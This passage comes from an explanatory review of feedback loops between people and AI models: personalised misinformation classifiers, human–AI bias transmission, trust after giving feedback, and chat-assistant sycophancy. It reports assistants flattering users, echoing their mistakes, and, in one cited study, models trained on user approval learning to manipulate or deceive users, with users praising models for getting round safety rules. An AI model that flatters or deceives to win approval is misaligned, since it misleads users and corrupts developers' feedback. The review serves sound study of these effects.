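Each retraining adds a small error, e, to the part of the previous error that the user has approved. With a fixed opinion, the prediction now settles at y + e/(1 − s) instead of y. If e is 2 points, the final error is 2.7 points when s is 0.26 and 20 points when s is 0.9.

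If Ruth's opinion also moves, a persistent bias keeps the prediction a fixed distance ahead of her, and she follows it until one of them reaches the end of the scale. With λ = 0.05, she moves about 0.13 points per round when s is 0.26 and about 0.67 points when s is 0.9. A one-off mistake has only a limited effect on her.

Some medical predictions tend to defeat themselves, whereas a personal model's predictions tend to confirm themselves. If a risk score warns that a patient will deteriorate, a doctor may act on the warning and prevent it. The records then show a high-risk patient who stayed well, and a new model trained on them may rate such patients as low-risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes how updating a score that already guides treatment can leave it miscalibrated in this way. With both medical and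 personal models, the recorded outcome differs from what would have happened without the model. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, 2025) suggests that removing outcomes the model may have affected could help, which is also one way to deal with swayed labels.

### A bias that passes from people to AI and back

These theories show what could happen, but experiments are needed to show how people behave in a loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, trained an AI on people's slightly biased answers and then showed its output to other people. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, tested how well people work with models of different quality and used the results to estimate where repeated retraining would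 lead. Neither study retrained a model on answers it had influenced. The tweet experiment did, but for only one session.

| | What the model learned from | Retrained during the study? |
|---|---|---|
| **Jahanbakhsh and colleagues** | One person's judgements | Yes, after about every four labels |
| **Glickman and Sharot** | The pooled judgements of 50 people | No |
| **Sühr and colleagues** | Optimal solutions found by a computer | No |

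In Glickman and Sharot's main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new groups, again half of them more sad, the network chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

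When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on the true labels, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. Participants' answers were only 63% accurate, and the researchers suspected that the noise in these labels led the network to exploit their bias. To check, they trained it on true labels with a bias of three percentage points added, and its bias was also three points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, its output was "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help to predict the labels, the best strategy is always to guess the more common one.

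So the error e that training adds can be large even when labellers are only slightly biased. This error could affect personal models in particular, because they learn from few labels and people's judgements are inconsistent. If a user is unsure about some posts and marks slightly more than half of them as false, the model might mark nearly all of them as false.

Next, another 50 people judged faces alone for 150 trials and then with the network for 300 more. On each of the later trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. They changed it 33% of the time when the network's answer differed and almost never when it matched. This directly observed switch rate is close to the 26% implied by the tweet experiment.

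More importantly, the network changed participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing its answer for that trial. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 50% when people worked alone to 56% across the trials with the network, and to 61% in the last 50 of those trials. Participants could not have copied an answer they had not yet seen. They had picked up the network's bias, which is the kind of change that λ represents.

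The size of the change roughly indicates how large λ might be. The network chose "more sad" 65% of the time throughout, and participants covered about three-quarters of the distance from 50% to 65%. If they closed the same fraction of the remaining gap on each trial, that fraction was about half a percent, or 5% over ten trials. The earlier value of λ = 0.05 would therefore be reasonable for a model that retrains every ten judgements, if opinions were as easy to shift as impressions of briefly shown faces. Opinions on a familiar subject, such as vaccines, are probably much harder to shift.

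The researchers also tested whether the same thing happens without an AI by showing the original answers to a second group of people instead of the network. The second group chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. Others who saw the second group's answers changed their own in only 11% of disagreements, and their first answers did not become more biased.

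This left two possible reasons for the AI's stronger influence: its answers were more biased, and people knew they came from an AI. To separate them, Glickman and Sharot told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and told others that a person's answers came from an AI.

| | Changed answer after a disagreement | "More sad" first answers in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answers, described as AI** | 33% | 61% |
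| **AI's answers, described as a person's** | 17% | 55% |
| **People's answers, described as AI** | 32% | 55% |
| **People's answers, described as a person's** | 11% | No increase over time |

The description strongly affected whether people switched, and both the description and the answers affected how biased people became. The user of a personal model knows that an AI is making the predictions and that it learned from the user. None of these conditions shows how people respond when they know both.

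Influence was not always harmful. In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, and saw an algorithm's estimate only after they had answered. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Working with one that overestimated by about 25 points made them overestimate too. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm, and their bias averaged 5 points and grew with practice. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but Glickman and Sharot found equally large effects. If users of a personal model are as unaware of its influence, asking them whether it has changed their views will not reveal much.

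Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect in which small errors grow into large ones. Their experiments support each step, from people to AI and from AI to people, but the researchers did not complete the loop by training a second network on the answers of the people the first had influenced. That network would have started from a bias of up to 61% instead of 53%, and might well have ended up more biased than the first. The people the first network influenced were also not the people who had trained it. The researchers leave open how long the effect lasts after people stop using the AI.

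### When people improve on the model

Sühr and colleagues ask what happens when a company retrains a model on its staff's decisions without ever learning the correct answers. A hospital might train a diagnostic model on doctors' diagnoses, give it to the doctors, and train the next version on the diagnoses they make with its help. The hospital can measure only how well the model matches the doctors' diagnoses, which may be wrong.

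The analysis compares how well a model performs alone with how well people perform when they use it. If people with an 80% accurate model reach 85%, the next model can learn from better data than the last one and start at 85%. If they reach only 75%, the next model will be worse. The process stops at a stable point, where people using the model perform as well as the model does alone. There may be several stable points, some much better than others, and a company that can't observe the correct answers won't know which one it has reached.

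Sühr and colleagues tested this in practice with the knapsack problem. Participants were given 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tried to choose the most valuable selection within a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of the highest possible value. They recruited 1,408 people and analysed results from 1,289. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, which averaged between 72% and 92% of the highest possible value.

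People working alone under the same payment rules scored 90.9%. Those with the weakest model scored 89.4%, slightly but not significantly worse, though the model itself scored only 72%. Those with the best model scored 92.6%, not significantly different from the model's own 92%. With each model in between, people scored higher than the model did.

Sühr and colleagues infer from this that a company could start with a poor model and still reach a stable point of about 92%. If the first model scored 72%, people using it would score 89.4%. A second model that learned perfectly from their answers would also score 89.4%. People using the second model would improve on it by less, and the gains would shrink with each new model until they stopped.

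The researchers did not run that sequence, because retraining on participants' answers would have required several rounds of experiments. Instead, they trained all six models in advance on optimal solutions. They checked afterwards that models trained on participants' answers covered a similar range of quality, but acknowledge that such models would probably not follow the same path. They also assume that each new model reproduces people's performance perfectly. If training adds errors of its own, as it did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the process could settle at a lower point or even run in reverse.

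Participants did not always submit the better solution, even though the screen showed the value of the model's solution beside the value of their own. If they had always done so, the stable point would have been higher. Larger bonuses did not improve the performance of people working without a model.

Someone judging tweets has no such number to compare, but with a personal model, the user's own unaided judgement can serve as the correct answer. By that standard, people always improve on the model if s is less than 1, because the rating they submit is closer to their own opinion than the prediction is. Their own opinion is then the only stable point. But Sühr and colleagues assume that the correct answer stays the same while the model retrains. That holds for a patient's illness, which a misdiagnosis does not change, but a model's wrong prediction can change a user's opinion.

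## Does giving feedback to a model make people trust it more?

In the two-equation model, a wrong prediction lasts longer when the user gives more weight to what is on screen. Teaching a personal model might change how much weight users give it. They might follow it more readily because they helped make it, or less readily after repeatedly correcting its mistakes.

Feedback usually makes a model more accurate, and it is reasonable to rely more on a more accurate model. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of the improvement. Most of the experiments below do this by deceiving participants, who believe they are adjusting or training a system whose output the researchers have fixed in advance.

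The experiments also measure different things. Reported trust is what people say about a system in a questionnaire, such as whether it "performs reliably". It can change while their reliance on the system stays the same, and vice versa.

### Customising a baseball forecaster

Solomon (2015), in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, asked 168 people to predict the scores of 12 past baseball games between unnamed teams. For each game, participants saw a table of statistics and then a forecast that they believed came from a statistical simulation, but that Solomon had written. Eight forecasts gave the exact final score and four had the wrong winner. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions but didn't see their results until the study ended, so they couldn't learn how good the forecasts were.

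Forty-nine participants could customise the forecaster. Before each forecast, they chose one to five statistics, such as home runs or winning percentage, for the simulation to emphasise. The other 119 were given a customiser's choices. Because people might prefer some settings to others, Solomon matched each of them with a customiser who had rated the 27 available statistics in almost the same way.

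Customisers picked the same winner as the forecaster about 7 percentage points more often than everyone else did (confidence interval 1 to 13). Overall agreement was 77%, so the rates were roughly 82% for customisers and 75% for everyone else. The odds ratio was about 1.7, with a wide confidence interval of 1.05 to 2.6.

Both groups saw the same forecasts, so a better forecaster can't explain the difference. Customisers accepted significantly more of the bad forecasts, and they accepted more of the good ones too. This counts against the idea that choosing statistics made them study the table more carefully and reach the right answer on their own more often, because they should then have rejected more of the bad forecasts. The two groups earned similar numbers of points (p = 0.52).

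The comparison has two weaknesses. Solomon did not assign people to groups at random, because he had to run the customisers first to get the choices he passed on to the second group. He found no meaningful differences between the groups in background or general trust in automation. The second group also knew that other users had chosen their settings, so some of the difference may come from doubts about strangers' choices rather than from customising.

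### Why customisers agreed more

Solomon tested the obvious explanation, that customisers thought they had improved the forecaster, by asking participants how well they expected each forecast to do before they saw it. Customisers did not expect significantly better forecasts, and at the end they did not rate the forecaster as significantly more accurate. They did feel much more in control of its accuracy (by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale), and they said its forecasts had been more important to their decisions.

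In a second experiment, with 62 people and no customisation, Solomon found that expectations can affect agreement. He told one group that the forecaster averaged 18 points out of 20 and had complete data. He told the other that it averaged 12 and had errors in its data, and he showed this group less convincing settings. On average, the first group put the chance of a correct winner at 84%, and the second at 68%. Both groups received forecasts of the same quality, but Solomon's estimates imply that the higher expectations raised agreement by about 12 percentage points.

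Customising raised agreement with the forecaster without raising expectations of its accuracy, so it must have worked in some other way. A questionnaire about accuracy would have missed the effect.

Solomon ran an earlier version of the baseball experiment in *Customization bias in decision support systems* (2014) and attributed the effect to people looking for confirmation. Someone who already favours the away team because it has a better pitcher might tell the forecaster to emphasise pitching, then treat a forecast of an away win as independent support.

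The 2015 results fit this explanation poorly. Participants agreed more often when the predicted winner was stronger on the emphasised statistics, but the pattern was similar among people who had not chosen those statistics and so could not have picked them to support their own view. But the comparison is imprecise and could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

Solomon suggests two other explanations but did not test them. People tend to value a product more if they helped make it, and the same might be true of advice. Alternatively, adjusting the settings may have tired people, leaving them less inclined to examine the forecast.

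### When the settings really change the advice

In Solomon's third experiment, the settings did affect the recommendations. In each of ten rounds, participants chose an exercise activity to suit a given set of preferences, then saw their score. Some could customise the recommender system, while others received recommendations of similar quality that they could not influence. Customisers were again more likely to choose a recommended activity, with an odds ratio of about 1.7.

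Another group saw a customised list and an uncustomised list side by side. When the activity they chose was on only one list, it was on the customised one 79% of the time.

This is a more realistic test of customisation than the baseball experiment, but weaker evidence of influence. Someone who tells a system to favour outdoor activities will probably favour them when choosing for themselves, so the customised list may contain more of what they would have chosen anyway. The same problem arises with a personal model.

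Participants also found the customised recommendations easier to understand. People who thought the system's logic was clear agreed with it more often, so some of the effect may come from understanding the system rather than from adjusting it.

Agreement with the recommendations rose for several rounds and then gradually declined among people who saw only customised ones, while it stayed about level among people who saw only uncustomised ones. The groups did not differ significantly in how they answered when asked whether they trusted the recommendations, so reported trust again did not reflect a difference in agreement.

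The recommendations did not improve people's choices overall. Participants without any recommendations scored about as well as those who had them.

### Algorithms that people can modify

Earlier work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when using it would improve their performance. Their *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it. According to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, even minimal control can have this effect.

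Being willing to use an algorithm is different from relying on a particular output. Someone may agree to use an algorithm because they can overrule it, and then overrule it often. They would still rely on it more than someone who refused to use it, but less than someone who accepted all its answers. For a personal model, the finding suggests that being able to correct mistakes could keep users from giving up on the model early, when it makes the most errors. The finding does not show that they would follow the model's wrong predictions more readily.

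Control can also affect how people judge the advice and how confident they are. Parra and Brusilovsky (2015) studied a system that recommended academic work and let some users adjust how it weighted different sources. These users considered the same recommendations more relevant, and they often accepted one immediately after adjusting the weights. Solomon describes a 1994 study by Kottemann and Davis in which people made financial forecasts with a spreadsheet. Those who could change its inputs were more confident in their decisions but performed no better than those who could not.

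### Correcting a face detector

Team members tend to trust a leader more if the leader considers their input, and less if the leader asks for it and then ignores it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan expected people to respond to software the same way (*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, 2020).

The study's 153 participants checked 90 photographs on which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and put errors in 18 of them. About half of the participants had to fix these errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. The others only marked each result correct or incorrect, and the researchers told them nothing about the system learning. In each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%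 over three rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

People who corrected boxes reported less trust in the system and underestimated its accuracy compared with those who did not. The researchers found no evidence that this depended on whether the system improved. People who corrected the system and saw it improve were more convinced that it was using their input properly than those who saw constant accuracy (d = 0.73). However, participants who saw an improvement did not report significantly more trust overall.

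Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting errors makes them more memorable. Participants could confirm a correct result quickly but had to spend time and effort fixing each mistake, so they may have remembered the system as worse than it was.

The two groups differed both in whether they corrected boxes and in whether they believed the system was learning. The same researchers separated these factors in the first of their three 2026 experiments. Some participants corrected boxes, while others only marked results right or wrong. Within each group, some believed the system was learning from them and others did not. The system was 80% accurate throughout.

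The other two experiments replaced the photographs with passages from textbooks. The table compares all four experiments. Each effect size is a generalised eta squared (η²), roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the factor accounts for.

| | Faces, 2020 | Faces, 2026 | Text, crowd workers, 2026 | Text, students, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 153 | 107 | 144 | 94 |
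| **Effect of feedback on reported trust** | Lower (η² = 0.049) | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.43) | Not significant (p = 0.23) |
| **Effect of feedback on perceived accuracy** | Lower (η² = 0.035) | Lower, but borderline (p = 0.050) | Not significant (p = 0.39) | Not significant (p = 0.42) |
| **Perceived accuracy over the rounds** | Depended on whether true accuracy rose or fell | Fell (η² = 0.022) | Rose (η² = 0.166) | Rose (η² = 0.045) |

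The researchers say in the abstract of the 2026 paper that correcting boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Their new analysis supports this only weakly. They found no significant effect on trust, and they classify the borderline effect on perceived accuracy as not significant. The clearest difference, which only just reached significance, was that people who corrected boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse over time (η² = 0.037).

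The first 2026 experiment also reused data from the 2020 study for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication. With only 107 people, it could easily have missed a small effect on trust. The 2020 result may be right, but it remains the main evidence that correcting a system lowers trust in it.

Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect on any measure, but participants may have held that belief only weakly. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, those who were supposed to think it was learning averaged 4.71 out of 7, not far above neutral.

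### Adjusting a text classifier

In the text experiments, a simple classifier predicted whether each of 45 passages came from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that had contributed most to its prediction. As with the photographs, it was right 80% of the time in every round.

One group reviewed the results without any suggestion that the system would learn. A second group corrected wrong guesses and rated how relevant the highlighted words were. A third did the same but could also replace the words with better ones and rank them by importance. The second and third groups believed the system was learning from them.

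None of this made a significant difference to reported trust or perceived accuracy. But all three groups, including the first, thought the classifier was improving, so the impression can't have come from teaching the classifier or from expecting it to learn.

The researchers repeated the experiment with students and varied the order of the passages, in case the original order had made the classifier appear to improve. The rise in perceived accuracy was smaller but still significant. The researchers suggest that participants had gradually adjusted their own idea of how to classify the passages and become more accepting of the classifier's reasoning.

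Most participants in the tweet experiment also thought that their model had improved. They were probably right, because the hidden models became more accurate. But the text experiments show that people can form the same impression of a system that hasn't changed, so the impression alone is poor evidence that a system has learned.

### Correcting facts and expressing preferences

The researchers explain the difference between the face and text results by what the feedback was about. A face has a definite location, so correcting a box repairs an obvious fault. There is no single correct list of the five most relevant words, so changing the list may feel more like matching the system to the user's own thinking. They point out that earlier studies in which people liked having control, including those by Dietvorst and colleagues, mostly let users adjust a system to their preferences.

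This is plausible, but the experiments provide limited support for it because they did not vary subjectivity while keeping everything else the same. The text classifier showed which words had influenced it, while the face detector gave no reasons. The researchers acknowledge that this difference could have affected the results.

The contrast between faces and text is also weaker than it appears. None of the three 2026 experiments found a significant effect of feedback on trust, so they provide no evidence that the effect differs between the two. A contrast appears only if the 2020 study is included, and even then, a significant effect in one experiment but not in another doesn't establish that the effects differ.

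The text task also included objective errors, because each passage came from either a history or a computer science book. Two of the groups corrected these errors, and neither reported significantly less trust than the group that gave no feedback, so correcting objective errors does not seem to be enough to lower trust. Both groups also gave their opinion on the words, which may have protected their trust, but the experiment had no group that only corrected the classifier's guesses.

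The contrast might instead come from how people divided their effort. With the photographs, all the extra work went into the system's mistakes. With the text, people also rated or rearranged words in passages that the classifier had got right. This explanation fits the researchers' original idea that correcting mistakes makes them memorable, and it would not depend on any difference between objective and subjective feedback.

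### What to expect for judgements of credibility

Judging whether a post is credible involves both fact and opinion. Whether vaccines cause infertility is a factual question, but whether a post exaggerates a real side effect is partly a matter of interpretation. If the researchers' explanation is right, users should lose trust in a model that detects misinformation when they correct it on factual questions, but not when they correct it on questions that are partly interpretive.

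With a personal model, however, the user decides what counts as an error. Someone who is certain that masks don't work will think the model is obviously wrong when it predicts "accurate" for a post recommending masks, even though other people would disagree. The user's confidence may therefore matter more than whether the question has a factual answer.

This would have limited any loss of trust in the tweet experiment, where the model erred more often on tweets participants were unsure about. If such tweets make up a growing share of a model's errors, reported trust might later rise even if correcting obvious errors lowered it at first.

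The explanation based on effort also predicts little loss of trust here, because rejecting a prediction took no more work than accepting one. Giving this feedback was more like marking a face detector's results right or wrong than redrawing its boxes.

Neither explanation predicts whether people would follow the model. Honeycutt and colleagues measured only opinions of a system, because their participants did not use it to make decisions. In Solomon's baseball experiment, which did measure decisions, people who had customised the system agreed with its forecasts more, even though they did not expect them to be better. Giving feedback could therefore lower people's stated opinion of a model while making them more likely to follow it.

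Customising the baseball forecaster had an odds ratio of about 1.7, similar to the 1.60 that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found between visible and hidden predictions, so an equally large effect from teaching a misinformation model would matter a great deal. But Solomon's customisers chose settings before they saw a forecast and never had to correct it. Their task was closer to writing instructions for a chat assistant than to correcting a personal model. The tweet experiment had no comparison group for testing whether correcting a model has the same effect.

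## Do chat assistants that adapt to one user produce the same loop?

A user and an AI can come to agree more because the user defers to the AI or because the AI learns to say what the user likes. A personal misinformation model only has to match its user, but a chat assistant is also supposed to be accurate, so it fails when it agrees with a user who is wrong.

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant 100 factual questions with two possible answers each, and they disagree on 30. The assistant is right on 20 and Ruth on ten. If Ruth switches to the assistant's answer on half of each group, they agree on 85 questions, and she has gained ten right answers and lost five. If the assistant switches to Ruth's answer on half of each group instead, they also agree on 85, but her answers haven't changed. She has missed ten corrections and may now feel surer of ten wrong answers. In the earlier formula for visible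 agreement, a + s(1 − a), s is the share of disagreements on which Ruth switches, and a rises when the assistant switches.

### Training on approval

Developers train assistants partly on users' reactions, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below an answer. The model may learn to agree with users because agreement gets better ratings, even though nobody who presses these buttons is asking for flattery.

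Imagine that a user's question contains a mistake. An answer that corrects it gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, and an answer that goes along with it gets one 75% of the time. The developer also uses a second score, based on accuracy and other qualities, which gives the correction 0.7 and the agreeable answer 0.6. If the thumbs-up data has weight v and the second score has weight 1 − v, the totals are:

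correction = 0.6v + 0.7(1 − v)

agreement = 0.75v + 0.6(1 − v)

The agreeable answer scores higher when v is above 0.4. A developer who raised v from 0.3 to 0.5 would therefore start training the model to agree with this user instead of correcting them, even though users' preferences had not changed.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained that the model was fawning. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its follow-up, *expanding on sycophancy*, explains that the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy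 in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. It judged these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would have looked like an improvement. Some expert testers had found the model slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the positive user ratings persuaded OpenAI to release it.

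This is the company's own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. The episode involved only one update, so it can't show whether sycophancy would have kept growing over repeated rounds of training.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2025) also found, in experiments with simulated users, that language models trained to win positive feedback could learn to manipulate or deceive users to get it.

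Praise in ordinary conversation is also a poor guide to quality. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of chat logs and found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In the examples the researchers looked at, users tended to praise a model for answering improper requests that it might have refused. In one collection, many praised exchanges were attempts to get round the model's safety rules. The paper also reports that simply training a model towards answers that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints can make it worse.

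### Pooled ratings and personal memory

Training on pooled ratings creates a feedback loop across all users rather than a separate one for each. The model learns what people in general reward, so if they reward flattery, Ruth gets flattered whether or not she likes it.

Memory can adapt an assistant to a user without any training. Suppose Ruth says she distrusts vaccines, and the assistant stores this. Its later answers about vaccines may be gentler or more sympathetic to her view. If that makes her more certain, she may express her distrust more strongly, and the assistant will store that too. Ruth and the assistant can influence each other this way, though it isn't strictly a feedback loop because no model retrains.

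In the two-equation loop, each new rating normally pulled a wrong prediction back towards the user's opinion. Memory also lacks this correction, because an assistant that stores a summary of Ruth doesn't usually check it against her judgement. A wrong summary might therefore persist until she notices it or says something that contradicts it.

### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

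Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how a real user's chat history changes models' answers. For about two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions. Each student averaged 90 queries in one continuous conversation.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student that a model had extracted from the history. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT‑4o scored the answers and, on a sample, matched the majority view of three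 human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| **GPT 5.1** | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| **Llama 4 Scout** | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| **GPT 4.1 Mini** | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

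For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it was based on, possibly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. The models may have responded to this as they would to a request to be supportive, in which case the instruction mattered more than the information about the student.

Another comparison suggests that knowledge of the user isn't the main cause. The researchers gave the models unrelated, computer-generated conversations of the same length as the students' histories. This raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, compared with 4, 12 and 25 for real histories. Much of the effect of a long conversation may therefore come from its length or from the presence of any earlier chat. The Llama figures are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude 55% of the unrelated conversations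 and 38% of the real histories after the model produced gibberish.

The figures in the table are also less precise than they look. The regression includes separate terms for men and for liberals, so each change strictly describes students who were neither male nor liberal, and there were only eight of those among the 38. Differences by gender and politics were not significant, so the average change across all students may be similar, but moderate differences could go undetected in a sample this small.

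Knowing the user mattered more when the researchers tested whether models adopted students' political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained policies with and without a student's history, and the student rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but the explanations matched students' views better when the model had guessed those views more accurately. On a four-point scale, similarity ratings were 0.20 points higher for Claude and 0.12 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini with each extra point of accuracy on a five-point scale.

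A model can tell people they did nothing wrong without knowing much about them, but it can adopt their politics only if it can work out what those politics are. Adopting a user's politics is closer to what a personal misinformation model does.

Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, quotes Jain's warning that people who outsource their thinking to a model over a long period may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape. The experiment did not test this, because it compared answers with and without context at one point in time and so can't show whether agreement grew from day to day. The students also never saw the answers to the dilemmas, so it can't show whether they would have believed them. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either kind of user context, which suggests the effect is not inevitable.

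### When the assistant repeats a user's mistakes

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tracked how errors passed from the user to the assistant and back within a conversation. For each of four imagined survival situations, 60 participants ranked items by usefulness, discussed their ranking with GPT‑4o, and then submitted a final version. The researchers scored the rankings against expert rankings, which they did not give to GPT‑4o.

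Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen. For each additional wrong item, the assistant's advice contained about 0.26 more wrong items. Participants' final rankings were worse when the assistant repeated more of their own errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final score was about 0.09 lower when the assistant repeated all of a participant's errors than when it repeated none.

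This pattern fits a cycle in which people's mistakes come back to them as advice, but the experiment can't show that the repetition caused the worse results. Someone who argued firmly for a wrong item might have led the assistant to repeat it, but would probably have kept it even without the repetition. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that repeats their errors or one that doesn't.

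The advice also got worse when it repeated more of the user's errors, but this is partly true by definition, since a list with more wrong items scores lower.

Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a language model is more likely to produce words that already appear in the conversation, so it may repeat an item just because the user mentioned it. An assistant's advice could therefore resemble its user's opinions even if its developer never trained it on user approval.

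Halfway through, all participants watched a short video that introduced AI literacy and warned them about sycophancy. Some then learned more about sycophancy and how to make the assistant more critical, such as by leaving their own assumptions out of the question. The others received general advice on writing prompts. The sycophancy training did not reduce the share of users' errors that the assistant repeated. It did make the assistant less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had (odds ratio 0.26), but the group that received this training had started with more of these matches, so it had more room to improve.

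### Five days with and without personalisation

People who come to rely more on a personalised assistant over several days might do so because it has learned about them, or just because they have got used to it. *Tailored to you*, a randomised trial by Google DeepMind, can help separate these explanations because it included a group whose assistant never learned anything about them.

The 992 participants discussed their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three versions:

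- The control version started afresh each day.
- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations, updated after each session.
- The survey version received a description of the person based on a long questionnaire about their personality, values, work and life. This description stayed the same throughout.

The researchers personalised two of the versions by adding text to the model's instructions. None of the versions retrained. Participants rated both personalised versions as much more tailored to them than the control version.

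After each session, participants rated the model and their conversation. The table shows how much four of these ratings changed per session in the control group, and how much faster or slower they changed in the other two groups.

| | Change per session, control | Extra change with memory | Extra change with survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Closeness to the model** | +0.15 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| **Usefulness of the model** | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
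| **Depth of the conversation** | +0.11 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| **Willingness to take its advice** | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

All four ratings rose significantly in the control group. Of the eight extra changes, only the 0.05 in the bottom right-hand corner was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.046, uncorrected for multiple tests). Participants also came to see the model as more competent, again regardless of personalisation.

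One measure did suggest a cycle in which people tell an assistant more because it remembers them, which then gives it more to remember. The number of pieces of personal information in participants' messages rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group (p = 0.011 for the difference). But this analysis was exploratory, and participants' own ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ between the groups.

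### Accepting good and bad suggestions

After the last session, participants listed unusual uses for a paper clip and could copy from 20 AI suggestions. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread. The researchers offered a bonus for valid ideas and defined over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions a participant submitted.

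Participants in the memory group submitted an average of 0.12 more impossible suggestions than the control group, and those in the survey group submitted 0.17 more, but neither difference was significant. The standard errors make an average increase of more than about half a suggestion out of ten unlikely in either group.

The memory group also submitted 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions (p = 0.027), the small effect mentioned earlier. This exploratory result was not corrected for multiple tests, so it may be due to chance. Even if the effect is real, submitting more plausible suggestions isn't over-reliance, because they were good answers. The result also doesn't show that memory helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones, because the researchers did not test whether its effects on the two kinds differed.

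The task is also a limited test of reliance on personalised advice. Everyone chose from the same prepared list, on a subject unrelated to their earlier conversations, so the task tested whether habits formed in those conversations would carry over. Participants knew there was no penalty for copying a suggestion, so some may have included ideas they doubted. A few of the "impossible" uses are also arguably possible, such as replacing a compass needle with a magnetised paper clip.

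### Growth over time needs a comparison group

To find out how much of a change over time is due to personalisation, a researcher has to subtract the change that happens without it:

effect on growth = (P₅ − P₁) − (C₅ − C₁)

P and C are the averages in the personalised and control groups, and the numbers refer to the first and fifth sessions.

In the survey group, willingness to take advice rose by about 0.13 points per session, or 0.52 from the first session to the fifth. The control group rose by 0.32 over the same period, so a study without a control group might have wrongly credited the whole 0.52 to personalisation. The survey group began 0.39 points below the control group and was catching up, so its extra rise of 0.20 does not indicate unusually high reliance.

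The memory group also began 0.34 points lower, although its model had no earlier conversations to remember on the first day. The model already had instructions to personalise its answers, and the researchers suspect that this difference in wording explains the gap. As with the memory profiles in the study by Jain, Park and colleagues, an instruction to personalise may have had an effect of its own.

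"Exposure" is a loose explanation for the changes that all the groups shared. Participants answered the same questions every day, which may have influenced their answers. The topics also changed, from an ideal relationship to a past hurt and a difficult conversation they needed to have, and this may explain some of the growth in depth. No group spent the five days without an AI, so the trial can't separate the effects of the repeated questions and changing topics from the effect of using an AI.

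The tweet experiment had no group that used a non-personalised model. If participants did come to rely more on their personalised model, they might have come to rely just as much on a general model of similar accuracy.

### Personal arguments and personal style

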